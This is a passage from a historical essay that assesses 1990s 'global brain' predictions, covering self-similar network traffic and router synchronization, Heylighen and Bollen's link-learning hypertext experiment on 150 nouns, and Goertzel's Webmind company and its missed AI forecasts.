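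About 140 people worked in the laboratory where the team made its first recording. Most of their workstations had no disks and fetched files from a central server. Less than 5% of the traffic involved computers outside the laboratory, so the brain-like pattern could arise without a worldwide network. Leland and colleagues also noted that the traffic generally became burstier as more computers took part, whereas engineers had expected the bursts to average out. Someone watching for a growing brain could easily have mistaken the increase in burstiness for development.

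The team suggested a simple cause that does not require computers to respond to one another: many computers switch independently between sending and silence, and most periods are short but a few are extremely long. If the chance of a period longer than *t* falls off as *t*<sup>−α</sup>, with α between 1 and 2, the combined traffic is self-similar with *H* = (3 − α)/2, because the long periods affect the total for minutes or hours.

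Crovella and Bestavros (1997), in *Self-Similarity in World Wide Web Traffic*, looked for the source of the long periods. They modified the Mosaic browser on 37 workstations at Boston University and logged 575,775 requests for web files in early 1995. In the four busiest hours, *H* was between 0.7 and 0.8. Transfer times varied enormously because file sizes did, and these sizes closely matched those of all the files on 32 web servers elsewhere. Users' pauses to think also varied widely, but less, so they contributed less to the pattern. Pictures and video weren't the underlying cause, since text files alone seemed to have the same uneven sizes.

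The match with the theory was only approximate. The transfer lengths gave an α of about 1.2, which implies an *H* of 0.9, higher than Crovella and Bestavros observed. *Scaling in Internet Traffic* (2017) later tested the relationship on 14 years of daily recordings from a trunk network connecting Japanese universities and found close agreement. Traffic also has slower patterns because millions of users keep to daily, weekly and seasonal routines, as *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (2025) points out.

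Engineers still generate artificial traffic from independent sources that switch on and off. *Is Forecasting Accuracy Enough?* (2026), a study of traffic forecasting for satellite networks, describes the method. The artificial traffic has the same long-range pattern as real traffic even though its sources never communicate, so the pattern is not evidence of a collective mind.

### Routers that fall into step

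Mayer-Kress and Barczys's most distinctive prediction was that brief periods of synchronous activity would appear across the internet, like the shared rhythms of neurons during perception. They conceded that it was unclear what "synchronous activity" would mean in a network.

Network engineers already knew of one way that activity on a network could become synchronized. Routers, the machines that direct packets, regularly send one another lists of the destinations they can reach. At the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, the routers on one network sent these lists every two minutes. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending them at the same moment, although nobody had programmed them to do so. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) explained how this could happen.

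Each router in their model starts the timer for its next message only after finishing its current work. If a message arrives while a router is preparing its own, the router handles both before restarting its timer. Two routers whose messages overlap therefore finish together and restart their timers together, so their next messages are likely to overlap too. A pair keeps its neighbours busy for longer than a single router does, so a third router tends to join them, and the cluster grows. Small random differences in timing break clusters up.

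The outcome depends on which tendency is stronger, and it changes abruptly with the number of routers. Below a certain number, the messages stay out of step, and if a power cut aligns them, they drift apart again. Above that number, they almost certainly synchronize. Adding a single router can switch the whole network from one state to the other.

This is very close to what Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted, a sudden change to synchronous activity when the number of nodes passes a threshold. But it is a fault, because other packets can get lost when routers all stop to process large updates at once. In 1992 at least 3% of test packets from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT disappeared, with heavy losses every 90 seconds on the path to MIT. Engineers traced the losses to routing updates, though not conclusively to synchronised ones. The remedy is to add randomness to the timers. Floyd and Jacobson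 calculated that the routers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, would need at least a second of randomness. Bouillard, Jard and Junier (2013) studied a more recent routing system with a related problem, and calculated how to stagger its updates so that they don't overflow the routers' memory.

Synchrony can also come from outside the network. Floyd and Jacobson mention users whose computers all fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. The requests coincided because they followed the same schedule, so the computers did not need to communicate with one another.

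### Why these signs cannot reveal a mind

A sign is evidence for a mind only if it is more likely to occur with a mind than without one. By Bayes' rule, observing the sign multiplies the odds that a mind exists by P(sign | mind) / P(sign | no mind). Self-similar traffic is almost certain in any busy network, and an office network in New Jersey already had it in 1989, so it isn't enough by itself to show that a mind exists. If its probability without a mind is 0.95, then even under a theory that guarantees it with a mind, observing it raises the odds by only about 5%.

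The same signs can appear without consciousness. During an absence seizure, large parts of the cortex fire together in waves about three times a second, and the patient loses awareness. The British engineer Harold Hurst, after whom the Hurst parameter is named, found persistent long-range patterns in the flow of the Nile. Doctors can learn something about consciousness from an EEG because they have compared many recordings with what patients did and reported at the time, but nobody can make that comparison for the internet.

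Mayer-Kress and Barczys also suggested a looser kind of synchrony, in which people in many places work on the same problem together. Their example was RSA-129, a 129-digit number published in 1977 as a code-breaking challenge. About 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries worked on it over the internet for eight months and helped to factor it in April 1994. But the organisers had planned this cooperation. They gave each volunteer's computer a separate share of the search, collected the results by email and did the last stage on one powerful machine.

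Mayer-Kress and Barczys raised consciousness only as a question, and they wondered whether people could detect a global brain any better than a neuron can detect a thought. But they predicted that it would sense the world outside the network, raise an alert when something important happened and choose its responses. Parts of the internet do some of this. Routers send traffic around a broken cable, and filters block attacks, but they serve many different owners, and nothing chooses a response for the whole internet. The single-mind claim is "not met" for agency, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys made no claim about experience.

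### A simulation of the Balkan war

Mayer-Kress and Barczys wanted to use the network for simulations before a global brain had fully emerged, and they took the war in Bosnia as their example. Existing mathematical models of war treated countries or armies as units. But the war in Bosnia also involved militias, partisans and bandits, and United Nations troops on the ground often ignored decisions made in New York. Mayer-Kress and Barczys therefore proposed simulating 18.2 million individuals, representing 4.5 million Croats, 2.2 million Bosnians and 11.5 million Serbs. Each simulated person would follow simplified decision rules, with probabilities for different actions. Flight, smuggling and aggression would emerge from these individual decisions, and policymakers could test measures in the simulation.

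Their method had eight steps. The modeller would set goals, such as reducing civilian suffering, and gather informal knowledge from discussion groups and mailing lists. The modeller would then diagram the main actors and how they influenced one another, and choose which parts were worth quantifying. The remaining steps were to find current data and existing models, link them across the network, run them many times to see where a small change could set off a crisis, and compare the results with the news. Mayer-Kress and Barczys also warned that people might plant false reports in the discussion groups, and hoped that readers would expose these reports by questioning their writers in public.

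A small version, called EarthStation, did exist. Mayer-Kress described it in the 1991 catalogue of the Ars Electronica festival in Linz. It linked simulations, charts and news clips in a network that users could rearrange as events changed. One component simulated an arms race among three nations and plotted the conditions under which spending ran out of control or alliances collapsed. The Balkan model itself seems never to have been built, and the war ended in 1995 through military force and ordinary diplomacy.

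The main obstacle was probably a lack of information about how people would behave, rather than a lack of computing power. Epidemiologists have since simulated whole countries person by person, including Britain in 2020, when the government was deciding how to respond to COVID-19. They can estimate how often people meet and how easily a virus passes between them. But nobody knows how likely a particular farmer is to join a militia if his neighbour does, and making 18 million such guesses is no more reliable than making one if the same mistake affects them all. The authors hoped to get better information from polls over the network, but hardly anyone in wartime Bosnia could have answered one.

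Researchers who forecast wars today mostly use statistics. The Violence Early-Warning System, which Håvard Hegre and colleagues started in Sweden, is trained on records of past conflicts and publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. It combines many models and sources of data, as Mayer-Kress and Barczys wanted, but it doesn't simulate millions of people or rely on a global brain. Mayer-Kress and Barczys's performance claim is "partly met" because networked groups have solved some problems that individuals couldn't solve, beginning with RSA-129. That verdict doesn't rest on crisis simulations, which they proposed as the global brain's main use.

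## Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen: a web that learns from its readers

Mayer-Kress and Barczys thought a global brain would appear once the network was large and busy enough. Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen, at the Free University of Brussels, thought growth would never make the web intelligent unless its links changed with use. They built a small network of this kind and let the public try it.

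In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) described two abilities of a brain that the web lacked. The first was using knowledge to guide behaviour, since the web only stored information. The second was correcting itself. The web, they wrote, "evolves, but does not adapt". An animal acts on what it knows, perceives the result and adjusts, but a link stayed on a web page no matter how many readers found it useless.

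Heylighen and Bollen thought the web was getting harder to navigate as it grew. Each author organised a small part of it, often badly, and nothing improved the connections between the parts, so the web as a whole was no better organised than they were.

A companion paper by Heylighen and Bollen (1996), *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, described how the web could develop from there. It would first learn, by strengthening the links readers used and suggesting new ones. Next it would think, as programs followed links on their own and combined what they found. It would then form new concepts and rules, an ability they called *metarationality*. Finally, its users would join it so closely that it became a "brain of brains". They took these stages from Valentin Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions, and placed the web of 1996 just below learning, at the level of an animal with fixed reflexes.

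### Three rules for links

The learning step rests on an idea usually credited to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are active in quick succession. Bollen and Heylighen applied it to pages that a reader visits one after another. Every possible link from one page to another has a strength, and three rules raise it:

- *Frequency*: when a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
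- *Transitivity*: when a reader goes from A through B to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- *Symmetry*: when a reader goes from A to B, the reverse link from B to A gains 0.3.

Each page displays its ten strongest links in order of strength. Suppose that a reader starts at "dog", chooses "cat" and then chooses "mouse".

| Link | Rule | Gain from one reader | Gain from ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
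| dog → cat | frequency | 1 | 10 |
| cat → dog | symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |
| cat → mouse | frequency | 1 | 10 |
| mouse → cat | symmetry | 0.3 | 3 |
| dog → mouse | transitivity | 0.5 | 5 |

Nobody in this example went straight from "dog" to "mouse", yet after ten readers that link is stronger than one that four people chose directly. If it becomes one of the ten links displayed, readers can go from "dog" to "mouse" in a single step. When one of them continues to "cheese", the link from "dog" to "cheese" gains 0.5. Repeating this process can shorten a long path that many people follow to one link.

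Some of these shortcuts are bad. A reader who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" strengthens the link from "cat" to "cheese", although cats have little to do with cheese. Bollen and Heylighen relied on other readers to ignore such a link, so that better ones would overtake it. They compared this process with evolution. Transitivity and symmetry produce variation, and frequency selects from it.

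Together, transitivity and symmetry can also connect two pages that merely lead to the same third page. If readers go from "cow" to "farm", symmetry strengthens the link from "farm" back to "cow". A reader who starts at "horse" may then go to "farm" and on to "cow", and transitivity connects "horse" with "cow", so the network links two related subjects.

But no rule weakens a link, so a once-popular link falls in the ranking only when others gain more strength. After thousands of readers have used the network, a few new choices make almost no difference. This suits word associations, which change slowly, but it would be a serious fault in a network of news pages.

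### The dog that licked mirrors

For the next step, thinking, Heylighen and Bollen borrowed *spreading activation*, a technique that began as a psychological model of human memory. A search starts by giving some activation to the items that match the question. Each item then passes activation along its links, more along strong links than weak ones. The new activation of item *j* is the sum of *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> over all items *i*, where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation of item *i* and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of its link to *j*. The process repeats until the search finds a satisfactory answer or the activation becomes too faint.

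In their example, a dog keeps licking the mirror and its owner wonders whether it is ill. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" works if somebody has described a mirror-licking syndrome. But the dog may be doing it because certain animals like to touch glass, and a page about that might contain none of the three words. Spreading activation can still find the page, because it follows associations from "dog" to "animal", "licking" to "touching" and "mirror" to "glass".

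In an invented example, each of the owner's words has an activation of 1, and the links to "animal", "touching" and "glass" have strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, so those three words receive activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. If each has a link of strength 0.5 to the page about animals that touch glass, the page receives half of their total of 1.9, or 0.95. A page about feeding animals, with a link of the same strength from "animal" alone, receives only 0.4. The right page ranks first even though it contains none of the words the owner typed.

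Heylighen and Bollen wanted small programs called software agents to do this across the whole web. An agent that reached a fork would split into copies and divide its activation among them. Copies that met on the same page would combine their activation. To stop the agents from multiplying like a virus, each would start with a limited supply of activation, perhaps in proportion to the computing power its owner was willing to use.

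A web at the next step, metarationality, could discover that most recorded dogs that licked mirrors had a particular nervous disease, and infer that the habit was a symptom, even if no vet had ever said so. This inference is risky because owners of healthy dogs seldom record such habits, so the records would make mirror-licking look like a stronger sign of disease than it is.

The last step was to connect people's thoughts more directly to the web. Heylighen and Bollen mentioned portable devices and speech recognition, and eventually chips connected to nerves, so that an explanation would come to mind as soon as the owner thought about the dog. The web would also look for gaps and contradictions in its contents and send questions about them to the people most likely to know the answers. Because people might refuse to reply, the web could require them to provide some knowledge in return for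 using it.

### A hundred and fifty nouns

Only the first step got a proper trial. Bollen and Heylighen took the 150 most frequent nouns from a standard collection of British English texts and made each one a page, which gave 150 × 150 = 22,500 possible links. They gave each link a small random starting strength. A visitor started at a random word, saw ten others and chose the one most closely associated with it. If none seemed right, the visitor could ask for ten more. The network ran in HyperCard, a program for the Apple Macintosh. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment* dates the experiment's two runs to 1995. The first used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry.

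It is unclear how many people took part. The paper's abstract gives several thousand participants, but the text gives over 600 in each run and some 1,200 in all. Bollen and Heylighen explained in a 1998 follow-up, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, that these were estimates. The server had received about 12,000 requests, and a typical visitor followed about ten links, which implies 1,200 visitors if nobody came back. By the same reasoning, the first run, with 4,600 requests, had only about 460 visitors.

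The network quickly became ordered. After about 2,500 choices, or 17 per word, most words had links to large groups of related words. The list of links for "mind" was meaningless at first, headed by "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the network, it was headed by "thought", "idea" and "research", and after 4,200 by "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view".

The two rules that create new links contributed a lot to this. Only about one visitor in four asked for a second list of words, so a good association that started with a low ranking had little chance of being noticed. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run gained their first strength from transitivity or symmetry, before visitors began choosing them directly.

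Bollen and Heylighen then looked for groups of words with many links among them and found nine. One contained "age", "century", "evening" and other words for time, and another "building", "office", "work" and "room". The groups make good sense, but they include only 83 of the 150 words. The largest, about knowledge and thinking, has 29 words.

In the first run, nearly all paths ended in that group, which Bollen and Heylighen called an *attractor*. A word with many strong links leading to it attracted more visitors, whose choices strengthened those links and created shortcuts to it. Words outside the group stayed poorly connected because hardly anyone visited them. In the second run, the symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating weaker links back out of the group.

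The attractor would matter far more on the web. Each run of the experiment collected around 6,000 choices, an average of 40 per word, but some words still received too few. Most web pages have very few readers, and a page's links can't adapt without readers.

### How much the experiment proves

The two runs had different visitors and different random starting points, yet their groups of words overlapped by 76%. In the follow-up, comparing the strengths of all the links gave a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical networks. This agreement is impressive for a system that began with random links, but Bollen and Heylighen accepted that two runs were too few to show that such a network always develops the same way.

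The task made agreement easier, because English speakers share most of their associations with common words and the instructions discouraged personal ones. The version that later stayed online warned participants against choosing "socks" for "dog" because their father hated dogs and wore red socks. The volunteers' age, sex and culture are unknown, and people who answered an appeal on newsgroups in 1995 were not typical of the general population.

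When people agree less, the first few users of a ranking that learns from choices can have a lasting effect, because the ranking also influences later choices. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let some 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands from a website. They divided many of the visitors among eight separate copies of the site, each showing how often its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. Success became less predictable when the site listed songs in order of popularity.

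Bollen and Heylighen also lacked an independent measure of what their visitors had in mind. They tried to compensate with a program that browsed the network according to a fixed table of associations. After it had trained 20 networks with 3,000 choices each, the correlation between the networks and the table averaged 0.82. The rules can therefore recover a set of associations from browsing. But Bollen and Heylighen had made the table from the results of the two public runs, so the simulation can't show that those results matched what people thought.

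A 2003 test did use outside judges. For *Dynamic Linking of Smart Digital Objects Based on User Navigation Patterns*, Elango, Bollen and Nelson made a page for each of 150 music acts and invited 15 people to browse them, starting from the rap group Public Enemy. After roughly 1,000 choices, they compared the network with two experts' ratings of how closely other acts were related to Public Enemy, and found a moderate correlation of 0.48. In this version symmetry added 0.5 and transitivity 0.3, the reverse of the original values. Bollen and Heylighen had always called those values largely arbitrary, and no experiment had compared alternatives.

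### Why the public web never learned

Bollen and Heylighen knew that the web would need new technical rules. When a reader follows a link from B to C, the browser can send B's address to C's server, which is enough for symmetry. For transitivity, C's server also needs a record that the reader reached B from A, and must then send a message to A's server so that the link from A to C can be strengthened. Another obstacle was that authors write links into the text of a page. A rival system, Hyper-G, stored links separately, which would have made it easy to add a list of learned links at the bottom of each document. In the follow-up, they said that their method could not be applied to the web as it then was.

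Ownership was a bigger problem than the technical changes. In the experiment, one computer controlled every page, and no visitor gained anything by cheating. On the web, a shop would have to accept a link to a cheaper rival on its own pages if its customers' behaviour created one. A fraudster could write a program that went from a popular page to his own ten thousand times. Heylighen and Donald Campbell had described such conflicts of interest the year before, and the three rules don't protect against them.

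To protect privacy, the main browsers now share less than they did, normally telling a server which site a reader came from but not which page. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs*, last changed in December 2005, still says that extending the rules to the whole web *might* produce a network like a global brain.

Bollen took the rules to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, whose research library had one owner and a shared purpose. *Biologically Motivated Distributed Designs for Adaptive Knowledge Management* (Rocha and Bollen, 2000) described two systems for recommending documents there. One used the three rules in their original proportions, but it left the links unchanged for readers, learned from records of their visits and made separate recommendations. The team applied it to 423 pages of Heylighen's website and to about 800 academic journals. For somebody interested in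 both the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* and *Artificial Intelligence*, it suggested titles such as *Cellular Immunology*, which a search for matching words would have missed. Rocha and Bollen reported very positive results, but this example alone doesn't show how useful a researcher would find the suggestion.

The other system, TalkMine, adapted the keywords that describe documents. Suppose philosophers of biology often search their own library together with one on computing, and "genetic algorithms" often appears alongside "natural selection". TalkMine would add "genetic algorithms" to the philosophy library's keywords, even if that library held nothing on the subject, and could then direct readers to the computing library. This is a modest version of forming new concepts, since the association is new to the library but people supplied both ideas.

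### Clicks as private property

Learning from readers did become normal on the web, but inside companies' own systems, and it didn't start in Brussels. In 1994 Paul Resnick and colleagues had already described GroupLens, which used people's ratings to predict which Usenet articles others with similar tastes would like. In 1998 Amazon began recommending products by finding pairs that the same customers had bought, a method close to the frequency and symmetry rules. In 2002 the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims showed that a program could learn from users' clicks to rank search results better.

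Google's founders had ranked pages mainly by the links that authors made, but clicks became important too. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the American government's antitrust case in 2023 that a system called Navboost uses 13 months of clicks to help rank results. The judge, Amit Mehta, found in 2024 that Google collects as much user data in those 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in over 17 years. People get better results from Google partly because of what earlier users chose, and they give Google their own clicks in return. This is roughly the exchange of knowledge for access that Heylighen and Bollen imagined, except that a company owns the knowledge gathered from users.

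They also foresaw that a promising link might lead to a useless page, so they suggested strengthening a link only if the reader stayed on the page long enough. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it began to favour videos that people kept watching over videos they merely clicked on.

Critics had told Bollen and Heylighen that a web based on popular choices would only strengthen conventional opinion. The two replied that authors' original links would remain untouched, and that a link competes only with others on the same page. Specialists read specialised pages, so their choices would produce specialised links. This reply works for pages that only specialists visit but is weaker for general pages, and their own first experiment drew nearly everybody into one cluster. Rocha (2001), in *Adaptive Webs for Heterarchies with Diverse Communities of Users*, listed positive feedback as a drawback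 of such systems. He still valued them because they can learn from a whole community without storing a profile of each person, whereas the large companies mostly chose to store profiles.

### The Global Brain Institute

Heylighen kept working on the idea for another thirty years. He became director of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels when it was founded in 2012, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). The institute studies how the internet can give rise to intelligence distributed across many people and machines. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) described the global network as a nervous system for a social superorganism.

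By then the meaning of the term had changed. Heylighen defined the global brain as the "distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" that interact over the internet, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Francis Heylighen’s*. In 1996, engineers still had to build a super-brain, and it would need links that learned. Under the newer definition, a global brain already exists, and the open question is how intelligent it is. Researchers can reasonably study that question, but the existence of a global brain is no longer a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

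Heylighen's most recent account, the 2026 essay *Collective Thinking*, is more cautious about what connection achieves. He warns of "collective stupidity", in which a group settles on a bad idea too early or repeats an early mistake until everyone believes it. He bases his hopes on *stigmergy*, the way termites and ants coordinate through traces left in their surroundings. An ant that finds food marks its path with scent, others follow and strengthen the mark, and trails that no longer lead to food evaporate. The links of 1996 worked in much the same way but without the evaporation, which Elango and colleagues had suggested adding.

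The essay reports an experiment in which about thirty people, mostly anonymous, edited one online document for an hour with no leader and no plan. One session had to write a story and another a discussion paper. The discussion paper seemed easier because people could work on separate sections, while a story needs a coherent plot. Heylighen presents these lessons as provisional, and the experiment did not compare the groups with thirty people working alone or in an ordinary meeting.

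Artificial intelligence has only a small part in the essay, where he asks whether people can increasingly collaborate with AI systems, as well as with one another, through shared documents of this kind. It is more prominent in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. The subtitle of a March 2026 post says that people's role in the age of AI is to grow information and not just consume it. Here, as in the 1996 vision, people are still part of the thinking system. A language model that answers questions by itself fits that vision less well.

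### The common-sense remark

Near the end of *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen wrote that artificial intelligence had disappointed people for forty years partly because intelligent behaviour depends on an enormous mass of common-sense facts, such as that a dog can't fit in a teacup. They argued that millions of users adding knowledge to the web in parallel "eliminates this bottleneck".

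This was an excellent guess about where the facts would come from. The best-known alternative was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand as formal rules. The staff had written millions of rules by the time language models learned much of the same knowledge from text that people had put on the web for other reasons. Heylighen and Bollen also rejected precise rules like Cyc's and preferred loose associations that depended on context, as in artificial neural networks, the kind of system used for today's language models.

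They were wrong to expect knowledge to accumulate in the links between documents, because a link holds very little information. The noun network learned that "mind" goes with "thought", but it could not have learned that minds have thoughts and not the reverse. Readers supplied the meaning each time they chose a word. Spreading activation has the same limitation, since it can find the page about animals and glass but can't explain the page's contents.

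In 1997 the American psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais published a program that learned from the text of an encyclopedia how words are related, without needing readers to choose links. It counted which words occurred in which articles and compressed the counts into a few hundred numbers for each word. On 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language, it scored 64%, about the same as foreign applicants to American colleges. Unlike a language model, it took no account of grammar or word order. But its results showed that the text itself contained associations that Bollen and Heylighen were trying to get from readers' clicks.

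The companies that built language models later went much further in this direction by training programs to reduce their errors in predicting text. They needed the millions of users that Heylighen and Bollen had described, but mainly for the text those users wrote. The web's organisation didn't have to improve on what it was in 1996, because a model learns from the sentences on a page even if no good link leads there.

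### Verdicts on the learning web

Heylighen and Bollen said it was safe to assume that virtually all human knowledge would be on the web "in the following years". This connection claim is "partly met". A vast amount of knowledge is on the web, but publishers keep many journal articles behind paywalls. Google had scanned more than 40 million books by 2019, but copyright prevents people from reading most of the recent ones in full. Much of what people know has also never been written down.

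Heylighen and Bollen predicted that agents in the thinking web would find the answer to practically any question that had an answer somewhere, even if the person asking could not put it clearly. This prediction has been partly met. Someone whose dog licks mirrors can now describe the problem to a chatbot in ordinary words and get several possible explanations, including the general ones. But chatbots still make mistakes and invent sources, so "practically any question" remains too strong.

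The single-mind claim has not been met. The super-brain required thoughts to pass from one user to the web and on to another. This does not happen, although some patients can move a cursor with a brain implant. In 1996, Heylighen and Bollen thought it impossible to predict whether the super-brain's users would come to share goals and values.

The route claim, that the web would become intelligent because its links learned from readers, is "partly met". Search engines and recommender systems now learn from readers, and the noun experiment showed early on that this can work. But page authors still create most of the web's links, and the ability to answer a vague question about a dog came mainly from programs trained on text.

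## Ben Goertzel and Webmind: a company that tried to build the internet's mind

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician, started a company to build his version of an intelligent internet, whereas Bollen and Heylighen tested their idea on 150 nouns. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) wrote that he, Bollen and Goertzel appeared to be the first researchers to propose concrete technologies for making the internet intelligent.

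Goertzel's company began in August 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation and later became Webmind Inc. It had 130 employees at one point, 60 of them in Brazil, according to Goertzel's memoir *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), dated a week after the company closed. Webmind shut down on 2 April 2001, before its main program ran fast enough for anyone to teach it.

### A mind that somebody has to design

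Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* dates Goertzel's first proposal for a "WorldWideBrain" to 1996. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from late 1996 or early 1997, Goertzel forecast that the internet would grow over "the next couple decades" into a largely autonomous intelligent system. At first this mind would be separate from people, who would interact with it through their computers. Later most people would merge with it, perhaps through connections to their brains. He thought Peter Russell's mind of humanity would arrive only in that second phase.

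Goertzel belonged to a mailing list that Heylighen ran for people who had published on the global brain. Most members thought commercial software was already moving the web towards intelligence and needed no help from theorists. Goertzel disagreed, arguing that connecting clever programs at random would no more produce a mind than connecting pieces of cortex at random would produce a working brain. Somebody had to work out how to organise the programs. His argument at least answers Heylighen's complaint that people who expect a mind to emerge never explain how.

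He wasn't entirely consistent, because the same essay says that a web mind might soon emerge spontaneously. By 2001 he had compromised, arguing that nobody could build a global brain, but that a program that read the internet, understood much of it and added new information could act as a seed and bring the whole network into a new state. *Creating Internet Intelligence*, his book from about the same time, forecasts that the internet "will become a mind in itself" once engineers understand how minds arise from networks of computers.

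Goertzel wanted the internet for its computing power. He thought no single computer could support human-level intelligence, but all the computers on the web together could. He considered a special supercomputer a bad investment because it would be out of date before anyone finished it. If chips double in speed every eighteen months, 100,000 of the best chips of 1996 are only as powerful as 25,000 of the best chips of 1999. A network, by contrast, improves whenever somebody buys a new machine.

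His own figures don't support this. He put the brain at 100 billion neurons or more and estimated that a workstation could simulate hundreds of very simplified ones. Even at a thousand per workstation, simulating one brain would take 100 million workstations, but the internet had only about 9.5 million hosts in January 1996. The argument against supercomputers is also weak. An outdated supercomputer is still as fast as it was when new, and its chips can exchange data far faster than home computers could over telephone lines.

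### Web pages as agents

Goertzel based his designs on his *psynet model*, which describes a mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in the world and in one another, and create new agents to represent what they find. Groups of agents that keep re-creating one another become stable thoughts. The population has to form both a hierarchy, from particular things up to general categories, and a web of associations like human memory.

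In the first WebMind design, each agent represented a web page or a pattern among pages, such as a category. Pages kept their authors' links, and the software added weighted links of its own. A new page would move around the network until it was close to pages with related content. Activation would then spread from it, and highly active agents would get extra chances to find better links. Unlike Bollen and Heylighen's network, which learned from readers' choices, this design was supposed to find the connections by itself.

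Goertzel knew that nobody could impose such a system on the whole web, so he hoped that individual websites would adopt it and exchange activation with one another. Each site would also record what other sites sent it and infer how they represented it. His own site contained papers on the mind, science fiction and pages about the actress Julie Delpy, and he expected it to develop three "subselves", one for each kind of visitor. Grouping visitors this way is a sensible way to predict what they want, but it doesn't give a site three selves, any more than sorting customers into three groups gives a shop three selves.

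The essay promised a public prototype in mid-1997. A 1994 attempt, written in the programming language Haskell, had accomplished little before running out of memory. Goertzel recalled that he started writing the next version in April 1997 and that his co-founder Ken Silverman took over most of the programming in September.

### Nodes, links and attention

By 2001 the design had become much more complicated. Two descriptions survive from that spring. *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, is a long technical overview, and Goertzel's *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001) is a shorter article. The AI Engine was the program meant to become a mind.

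Webmind's software stored knowledge as nodes and links. A node could represent a word, a text, a series of prices, a concept or an action. A link represented a relationship and usually carried two numbers, one for the strength of the relationship and one for the system's confidence in that strength. There were about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link.

Suppose the system took in a news report about an oil spill. The system would create a node for the report and link it to nodes for the words in it, then analyse the grammar and add nodes for the facts and ideas. Programs called *wanderers* moved between nodes, picked pairs and compared their links. If "spill" and "leak" had many links in common, a wanderer could connect them as similar. Other programs searched for patterns linking texts to numbers, and might find that oil companies' share prices tended to fall after such reports.

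The system could also infer things it had no record of. In one of Goertzel's examples, it infers that birds can fall from the facts that birds fly and that flying objects can fall. It needed such inferences because it had to delete most of its observations to save memory, keeping the general pattern that birds fly but not the records of individual birds.

Attention determined how much processor time each node got. The system calculated a node's importance from its activation and from how useful recent work on it had been, and gave more time to important nodes. Activation spread along the links, so the neighbours of an important node tended to become important too. To answer a user's question, the system created a node for it and spread activation from there, much as Heylighen and Bollen had proposed for the web. It could measure its success by how often the user had to rephrase the question.

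Goertzel had hoped that a few general kinds of agent would be enough, but in 1998 his team concluded that they were not and began adding separate modules for reasoning, language, numerical data, evolutionary learning and "psyche" (feelings and motives). Pei Wang, the first paid employee, contributed much of the reasoning module, drawing on a system he had been developing for years.

The team had the most trouble with language. They first tried to have the program learn it from patterns in texts, which worked badly. They turned to grammatical databases compiled by linguists, and then planned to teach a "Baby Webmind" by letting it handle files alongside its teachers. It would understand a family's move to a new house by analogy with moving a file to another directory. This part wasn't working when the company closed. Learning from patterns in text, which the team had given up on, later succeeded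 in language models that had far more text and computing power.

The plan to use the whole internet as hardware also shrank, and the internet was becoming mainly something for the program to read. The AI Engine ran on groups of powerful machines, and an add-on called Webworld was meant to send background work to weaker computers elsewhere.

### Products that did without the mind

In 1998 the company assumed that its products would run on the AI Engine, but the two main ones ended up using only parts of it because simpler software was enough.

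The Market Predictor combined news with price data to forecast financial markets. Goertzel reported good early results but found it almost impossible to sell, since traders had heard similar claims from too many people. By 2001 a small fund was using it. The company also tried using the predictor to pick out the best messages on financial discussion boards. This failed because messages that nobody wants to read, such as a hundred saying "Microsoft sucks", may still help to predict a share price.

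The Classification System, which sorted documents into categories, found a few customers, including the American office of a large Swiss bank and NetCurrents, which sold reports on what people were writing online about particular companies. Goertzel claimed that the system was 98% accurate and that rival products were 40 to 60% accurate, but he described no test. The company also built a search engine and a program that let shoppers make vague requests, such as for a fairly cheap computer with a very big monitor. The AI Engine mostly provided such products with a kind of automatic thesaurus, a list of related words and concepts that simpler programs could use.

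### Forecasts with dates

Goertzel gave more precise dates than any of the other forecasters.

| Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | The internet becomes a largely autonomous, worldwide intelligence | about 2017 |
| March 2001 | AI Engine 1.0 holds intelligent conversations in English | autumn 2002 |
| March 2001 | AI Engine 2.0 proves theorems and improves its own code | December 2003 |
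| April 2001 | A version may match people in overall intelligence | about 2005 |

None of the predicted advances happened on time. The 2001 forecasts depended on the company or a successor having money, and Goertzel and colleagues warned that the closure had already disrupted their schedule. That is a fair excuse for missing a date by a year or two, but the team had also thought in 1999 that real intelligence was "just around the corner", shortly before deciding to rewrite the core of the program from scratch.

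Their estimates of progress were not reliable either. In March 2001 they thought they had written 85 to 90% of the code for "real AI", and in April Goertzel called the thinking machine three-quarters finished. The remaining work included tuning and teaching the program, and nobody knew whether those would succeed.

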